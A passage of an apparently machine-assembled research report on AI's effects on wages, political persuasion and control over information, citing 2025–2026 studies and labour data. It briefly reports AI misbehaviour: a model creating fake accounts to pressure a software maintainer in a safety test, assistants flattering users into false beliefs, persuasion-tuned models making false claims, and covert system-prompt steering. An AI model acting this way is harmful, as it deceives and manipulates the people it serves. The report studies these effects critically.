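Restrepo's guarantee also fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of. The region without AI would then have to compete with the AI economy for land or fuel, and might be unable to afford them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in January 2025, expects such resources to become scarce eventually anyway, and thinks this could push human wages below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive.

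A simple example shows how. Suppose that

output = *N*^0.7 × *T*^0.3,

where *N* counts all workers, human and digital, and *T* is a fixed amount of land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = 0.7 × (*T*/*N*)^0.3.

If digital workers increase *N* a thousandfold, output rises 126-fold, but the wage falls to about an eighth of its old level (1,000^−0.3). Someone who used to earn $60,000 would earn about $7,500.

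Better technology could make up for this. In the example, technology that made everything eight times more productive would bring wages back to where they started. That would take about 105 years if productivity grew by 2% a year, or 22 years at 10%. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, because a larger population of digital minds would also do more research. But technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, adding more digital workers will reduce wages again.

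Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation limited how far wages could fall. When wages dropped below subsistence, people died, workers became scarce and wages recovered. Digital workers would remove this limit, because competition could push wages down to what it costs to run a digital worker, as it does for Hanson's ems.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The limits of technology give good reason to expect this eventually, but little evidence about whether it will happen in the next 20 years. The 20-year forecast depends on digital workers multiplying much faster than the factories, railways and power lines they would need to be useful. That could happen, since compute doubles every few years while doubling the US rail network would be an enormous project, though digital workers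 could also help build the railways.

Machines have been raising wages for two centuries. But an AI that could also take the new jobs that automation creates would have the same effect on wages as another worker. Until AI can do that, it is partly a tool, and it may continue to raise wages as earlier machines did.

### The comparative advantage reply

Many people answer such forecasts with comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is worse at everything can gain by specialising. The economics writer Noah Smith made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted with clarifications about two years later. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work.

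Suppose that an AI running on a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but for every hour it spent with patients, it would give up $2,000 worth of engineering. It makes more sense to use the AI as an engineer and leave the patients to the human doctor, so that together they produce $2,200 an hour.

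This works only because there is not enough compute to do both jobs. Human brains do not use compute, so a shortage limits AI but not people. Smith thinks the shortage could last. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have not changed much, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute.

Salib and Goldstein also point out that this protection fails if AI and people need the same scarce resource. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they took up urban land and human labour that had become more valuable in other uses, so their owners got rid of them. If energy were all it took to make more compute, AI could price people out in the same way. Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened, and supports laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and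 land. Smith and Barnett largely agree on this point, although their headlines suggest they disagree.

Barnett points out that comparative advantage also does not determine how much a job pays. Suppose compute became so plentiful that the best remaining engineering job for it was worth only $50 an hour. An AI appointment worth $1,000 to a patient could then cost $50, which would be a better deal than an appointment worth $200 with a human doctor, even if the doctor charged nothing. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work might pay too little to live on.

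Smith replies that compute can never become that plentiful, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. The value of compute would rise without limit, and wages could rise with it. In Restrepo's model, however, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level, because once computers can do all the bottleneck work, extra compute only produces more of the same mix of things. Compute never becomes free, so wages don't fall to zero, but they also stop rising. Smith imagines rich people paying $300 for a haircut, but in Restrepo's model they would do so only if a machine that cut hair equally well cost at least $300 to use.

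The main exception would be work that people want a human to do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggles and achievements matter to fans because they are human. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, such as an AI therapist who knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. That assumption is more convincing for therapy than for sport. If people spent a large share of their new wealth on human company, teaching or performance, wages in those jobs could rise with the economy. Nobody knows how large that share would be, and today's preferences are a poor guide because few people have been offered an equally good machine.

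### Who would lose pay first

Wages could change gradually or suddenly. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which people remain a valuable complement to machines until machines can do every task. Wages then drop abruptly, though not to zero. Restrepo finds that the speed depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate one task at a time and total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill may dip. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly.

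Suppose a legal assistant does research, drafts documents and deals with clients. Once AI can draft, assistants can spend more time on the other two tasks, and their pay may even go up. When AI can do all three, they have no other task to move to, and their pay falls to the cost of the compute that would replace them. Two people with similar qualifications could therefore have very different incomes for several years, depending on which tasks AI could do first.

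*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this transition with three groups of workers. Those whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, compete with it on price, so their wages fall even while the economy grows. Wages grow faster than GDP for machine-learning engineers and others who can build AI, because AI companies and ordinary employers compete to hire them. Wages grow in line with GDP for doctors, teachers and others who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

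These results do not depend on the number of workers in the first group, because the price of AI sets their wage. But the model does not cover an AI that could replace the engineers and doctors too. It also assumes that workers make AI without chips or data centres, so in its competitive version all income goes to workers. It is therefore more useful for studying inequality among workers than the division of income between workers and owners.

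### What had happened to jobs and pay by late 2026

US workers received 52.7% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. On a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of this income.

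Most of the decline happened before today's AI existed. The labour share of non-farm businesses peaked at 66.2% in 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*), but since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. So before AI could have had much effect, the share was usually already 7 to 10 points below its 2000 level, out of a total fall of 11 points.

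Pay has not fallen. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7%. This matches Restrepo's prediction that pay will hold up while its share of income shrinks, but the effect is tiny and has many possible causes besides AI.

The evidence on jobs is stronger for office work than for the economy as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The study found that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

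These workers are missing mostly because employers never hired them, not because of layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. Young people who cannot get a first job may never gain the experience they need for a better one. But the researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates have risen and many companies overhired during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

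The Economist was more optimistic in September, when it estimated that AI had created about a million US jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026). This does not contradict the Burning Glass finding, because a count of layoffs leaves out people employers decided not to hire.

AI may be affecting pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and measured each one's exposure to AI by how much people used Claude for its tasks. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, but there was no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. The estimated loss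 is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

If AI were the main reason for the missing white-collar jobs, employment in the occupations that use AI most should have fallen relative to other occupations. Edlich and Slok did not find this, which is some reason to think that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain part of the gap. But their data stop in 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

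Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and that AI might even be adding jobs. But he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, and warned of serious disruption if the change came quickly, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). None of this evidence can settle the argument between Restrepo and Barnett, because both describe an economy in which machines can do everything, but it does show that the labour share can fall for decades while people keep working and their pay keeps rising.

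### Who would own the machines

Ownership would matter more than wages in either model. In Restrepo's economy with 10^28 operations a second of compute, if all 8 billion people owned equal shares of the compute, each would get about 125 times as much from it as from work. Someone who owned none would have only a wage, which might be as high as before AI but would be less than a hundredth of everyone else's income.

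In the land example, owning nothing would be disastrous. Suppose that everyone starts with an average wage and an average plot of land. After digital workers increase the workforce a thousandfold, the wage falls to an eighth but the income from land rises 126-fold, so each person is about 38 times richer. Someone without land gets only the smaller wage. Land still earns 30% of all income, while the share from human wages falls from 70% to 0.07%. The remaining share, almost 70%, goes to the digital workers' owners or, if the law gave digital workers property rights, to the workers themselves. Smith assumes that people own AI, and lists the possibility that it might demand to own itself as a separate worry.

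Competition will partly determine how many people share in the gains from AI. Barr hopes that AI will become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, so that small businesses can use it to grow. If a few companies dominate the market instead, most of the gains will go to their shareholders. A monopoly might protect some jobs for a while. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI, so employers use less of it and the wages of replaceable workers fall more slowly, but the economy also produces less.

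Governments could tax the winners to compensate the losers. Jackson and Kanik find that, because AI increases total output, taxes on the workers who gain most could leave every group better off than before AI. The right tax rate depends on the aim. If the government only wants replaceable workers to be able to buy as much as they did before, the rate rises at first, then falls as the winners' incomes grow and a smaller share of them is enough. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. When a monopoly produces the AI, a tax on its profits raises too little in the early years to cover the losses, but eventually raises enough by itself.

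If AI could do all work, there would be few high wages left to tax, and governments would have to tax compute, land or profits instead. Restrepo suggests using the proceeds for a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. This resembles proposals to guarantee humans a share of wealth. Barnett also thinks people could live well on dividends, public payments or charity after their wages fell below subsistence. Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that a public income would make citizens dependent on the state.

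Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend revenue from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. This would work well for the next few years, while there is still plenty of useful work that AI cannot do. In Restrepo's economy, a care worker could still earn more than the compute to replace them would cost, but only while voters or officials were willing to pay the difference.

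## How well can AI change what people believe?

If machines did most of the work, people's livelihoods would depend on political decisions about taxes, public jobs and who owns the machines. Voters could still make those decisions, but their votes would protect them only if they could make up their own minds.

Suppose someone is undecided about a tax on data centres. An AI could persuade them with reasons, for example by showing how much the tax would raise and who would pay it. They could check the figures and reject the argument. The AI could also manipulate them by bypassing their judgement, perhaps by inventing a scandal about the tax's sponsor or playing on their loneliness. Or they could become dependent on the AI. They would be used to asking it about everything else, so they would also ask it how to vote and follow its advice, even though nobody had argued with them or deceived them.

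In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves "enfeeblement". Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss is serious only if people needed the skill to understand the world, work out what they value or act on those values.

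Researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than manipulation or dependence. Most experiments measure how much people's opinions change, which is little help in determining whether the AI engaged their judgement or bypassed it.

### How far a conversation with AI moves opinions

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. They found no difference between how much AI and human communicators changed attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

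Later models did better. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans each spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Without them, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human. Human debaters did not benefit from having the facts.

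An 81% increase in the odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 20% of participants would have ended up agreeing with a human opponent, for example, about 31% would have agreed with GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage was unclear on topics about which people had strong opinions. Participants had to defend a side chosen at random, and in every other version of the experiment they tended to move towards the side they had just defended. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the debate, so their results don't show how long the change lasted.

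In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the change remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The model had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed with it. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose.

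Experiments in Canada and Poland had similar results. In Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than 10 points. People may have been easier to persuade on that question because they had thought less about it than about Trump.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 changed opinions 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

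Not every experiment has found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that on controversial issues in the United States, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British results on tailoring mostly agree with this. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point.

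Salvi and colleagues' result is the exception, possibly because they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Personal facts may help a debater who can make only a few points choose the right ones. In a long conversation, a model can try many arguments, so it may have less need to choose.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Most of these studies did not compare AI with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, a random group of online workers, and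 the top tenth of entrants in an online persuasion tournament.

In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, they discussed British policy issues. The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
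|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among listeners who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

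Coaching helped very little. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because people gave up real money, though the amounts were small.

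### Why AI persuades, and what happens to accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limits changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so this test alone cannot show which mattered most. But across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were also more persuasive.

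The 2025 experiments support this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight instructions, and the most effective was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did "deep canvassing", in which political campaigners try to change minds through long, personal conversations.

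Training for persuasion also helped. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Making models bigger had less effect than changing how developers trained them. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5.

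The changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and six or seven of them would be false, compared with about one false claim per conversation for the average AI in the study.

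The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a computational social scientist who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that must produce many supporting facts may run out of true ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models made more false claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

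In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. The AI made its 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them.

This kind of persuasion uses factual claims and arguments, which people are free to reject, but it works about as well when the claims are false. The same methods moved people towards both Harris and Trump. A voter's change of mind after such a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the new opinion is better. Whether a ban on manipulation should cover this kind of persuasion is a difficult legal question.

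AI persuasion could still leave people better informed than they are now, if its claims were accurate and it replaced campaigning that was more misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Since listeners could not tell the difference, accuracy would depend on the companies that build and run the models.

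### Flattery, advice and companionship

In everyday use, people mostly ask AI for help or advice, without anyone having instructed it to persuade them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined the persuasion that still occurs in these conversations and compared it with human replies on the same topics on Reddit. The Reddit users relied more than the AI on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. The researchers suggest that this difference may help explain why AI persuades people and why they see it as impartial.

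*Who's in Charge?*, which found assistants writing people's personal messages, also measured how often AI might distort what users believe. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or did the research with its staff, used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

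Flattery was the most common cause of distorted beliefs. Some users thought that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant agreed emphatically, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The assistant rarely invented false information. More often, users asked for confirmation, got it, and used it to build a more elaborate theory.

The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer cases. In about one in 2,000 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In about one in 5,600 conversations, users had acted on the AI's advice in a way that did not reflect their own values. Some sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss people who never returned to the conversation to describe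 what happened.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trains its models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The ratings support the part of Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that tell them the truth.

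But the study has no comparison group, and someone who believed in a conspiracy might have found just as much encouragement in an online forum. Flattery also strengthens whatever each person already believes, so it could damage many people's judgement without moving the public towards any particular policy. An operator who wanted to move the public towards a policy would have to use the trust that flattery had built to argue for something users did not already believe.

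In a November Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to look for an AI friend.

The survey does not suggest that AI is replacing human friends altogether. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so at least three-quarters of those who had used an AI companion must have had one. These friends could offer a second opinion. Young people may also ask an AI for advice without depending on it, and the figures do not measure how often they follow it.

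### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversations on policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but only by 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

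People also have to listen. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot. They might pay more attention to a friend or a doctor, and nobody knows whether AI would be more persuasive than someone they already trust. They might also dismiss arguments that they knew came from AI, although labeling arguments as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far.

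Rival campaigns can cancel each other out. Suppose two candidates' chatbots each move listeners 3 points, and one reaches 20% of voters while the other reaches 5%. The first candidate gains a net 0.45 points of support across the electorate. If only a third of the effect remains a month later, the gain is 0.15 points, which could decide a very close election but not most elections. In this example, doubling the number of people a chatbot reaches helps as much as doubling its persuasiveness, and reaching more people may be easier.

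Real influence campaigns have had mixed results. The news site The Record reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and forged documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to publish or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. Both campaigns relied heavily on older methods, so they are a poor test of what a persuasive chatbot could do in conversation, and OpenAI can report only the campaigns it has caught.

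An AI can put pressure on someone without winning an argument. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

### When persuasion would amount to domination

Domination in Pettit's sense depends on what a party could do, so the limited success of past campaigns does not settle whether AI could dominate people by changing what they believe. But the power would have to be reliable. An AI that can shift a willing listener's views by 13 points, with most of the shift disappearing within a year, influences that person without dominating them.

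For persuasion to support domination, its effects would have to last or be renewed. Suppose that one conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and that 40% of any change remains a month later. If they had one such conversation every month, and each worked as well as the first, their opinion would eventually be about 7 points from where it started just before each conversation and 17 points just after. Researchers have not yet shown whether repeated conversations add up in this way. If they do, the most powerful persuader might be an assistant or companion that people already talk to every day.

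The effects would also have to persist when people hear opposing arguments, and extend to decisions that matter more to them than a £1 bonus. Someone who hears one side from an AI and the other from friends, journalists and a rival AI may end up believing roughly what they did before.

Finally, one person, company or group of cooperating AIs would have to control the persuasion, and the people affected would have to be unable to escape it. The experiments give some reason to doubt that control would be so concentrated. If training can make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one, many groups could afford a good persuader. But if a few companies owned the best ones, they could decide which positions their models would argue for, which would give them power over public debate even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

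Dependence might lead to domination more easily than persuasion would, because someone who asks an AI what to think has no firm opinion for it to overcome. If millions of people relied on one company's assistant to tell them how to vote, the company could change an election by changing the advice. People who could not question the advice or switch to another assistant would be in the company's power even if the advice were good. *Who's in Charge?* does not show anything close to this. The serious cases it found were rare, and the highest rates were in conversations about people's private lives.

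A more direct test would give randomly chosen volunteers an assistant that favoured one political side for a year, without telling them which side. They would still see the usual news and could use other assistants. Researchers could then compare their votes with those of people who had used a neutral assistant, and see whether the volunteers changed their minds after learning about the bias. Doing this during a real election would be hard to justify. AI companies could learn something similar by tracking how users' opinions change after updating a model that millions of people use, but outside researchers would need access to the companies' records to check the results.

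## Who controls the information people rely on, and would transparency rules help?

People can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion if someone else has chosen which facts they see. A voter undecided about a tax on data centres might ask an AI to summarise the local news. If the summary leaves out a nearby data centre's effect on electricity bills, the voter will vote without knowing something they would have cared about, even though nobody has lied to them or argued with them.

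People could lose control over information in several ways. AI could select and summarise most of what they read. The people who run a model could change its instructions without telling anyone. AI systems that screen job applicants, products and research could favour AI-written work. And AI agents could exchange more messages than anyone could check. A company that secretly controlled what its users learned could dominate them in Pettit's sense, whereas a bias that nobody chose could only marginalise them.

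### AI as gatekeeper

Editors have long decided what people read, but everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same one, so rivals and critics can see what it left out. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each user. Unless users compare their answers, nobody outside the company knows what the assistant is telling them, and someone who reads only an assistant's summary cannot tell what it left out.

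Some evidence of a consistent slant comes from AI that edits people's writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models only to improve the writing in people's posts on contested subjects such as feminism, abortion and atheism. Gemma 3, a small Google model, shifted the opinions in the posts on every topic, making them more favourable on all except atheism.

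The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict this slant. They expressed a positive view of atheism, yet their edits tended to push posts against it. The slant was also easy to change. Adding conservative text before the request weakened the bias in favour of abortion, and adding more reversed it. Whoever writes a model's instructions could therefore tilt a debate even if a person had signed every post. People can reject a slanted edit to their own post because they know what they meant to say, but they have no such protection when AI summarises something they have not read.

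Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, also worries that people who rely on the same few assistants will come to think alike. Gesnot cites an experiment in which stories written with AI help were more similar to each other than stories written without it. This is only weak evidence about political opinions, since people can borrow a plot from an AI without adopting its views.

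### Changing a model's instructions

Developers steer a chatbot partly through its system prompt, a set of instructions given to it before each conversation and normally hidden from users. On 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and business software.

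In an explanation published by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised, that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had got around the normal review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers day and night. It did not name the person responsible or publish the wording of the change. When users asked, Grok blamed a rogue employee, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of what happened inside the company that runs it.

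Users noticed the change within a day because it was clumsy. Publishing the prompts proved to be a limited safeguard against subtler changes. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, and pointed out that the company was still updating the public copy by hand.

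A slant can also arise without any instruction. In the same month, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. Willison reported that xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok not to rely on Musk's or the company's stated beliefs. The earlier prompt gave readers no reason to expect the problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed even less than xAI, publishing nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

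*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of a better-hidden instruction. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

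The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret instructions by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

The main reason seems to be that basic income rarely came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but the subject came up in an average of only two or three conversations per person over the whole eight weeks, and never for 40% of the group. Hidden instructions worked better when users did raise the relevant subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a secret instruction to be positive about social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard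 deviations. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

The experiment is reassuring about arguments that a company slips into unrelated conversations, but less so about an assistant that people ask how to vote, because those users raise the subject themselves. A company can also steer users toward a subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. In the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%. The researchers made these changes for all three groups, so they could not measure whether the choice of stories itself influenced opinions.

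### AI judges that prefer AI writing

People also lose control of information if AI decides whose work gets attention. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models to choose between products, research papers or films. Each choice was between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. A few research assistants made the same choices without knowing who wrote what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the item GPT-4 had described.

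| Type of text | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisement | 89% | 36% |
| Abstract of a research paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film summary | 70% | 58% |

The human judges preferred human-written advertisements. If GPT-4 had simply written better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. There were only 13 human judges, six for each type of text, so the human figures are rough. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, AI and human judges chose the AI-described film equally often.

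Each model might have favoured its own writing, or all of them might have shared a taste for AI writing in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed almost 22,000 of these choices and found no detectable preference for a model's own text, though the data could not have revealed a preference much smaller than about four percentage points. A shared taste is harder to avoid than self-preference, because a person who writes without AI cannot escape it by looking for an employer or shop that uses a different model.

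Newer models also score writing differently depending on which AI wrote it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the results. Every evaluator gave lower scores to letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop. In the worst combination, about 8% of well-qualified candidates lost out to weaker ones only because of which model wrote their letters. Several evaluators also favoured their own letters, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advertisement, explained most of these differences.

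Showing the evaluators a CV as well as the letter cut the most popular writer's advantage by about three-quarters. Employers can therefore reduce the bias by giving AI judges more facts and less prose. If they don't, applicants who want fair treatment will have to pay for a good model, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

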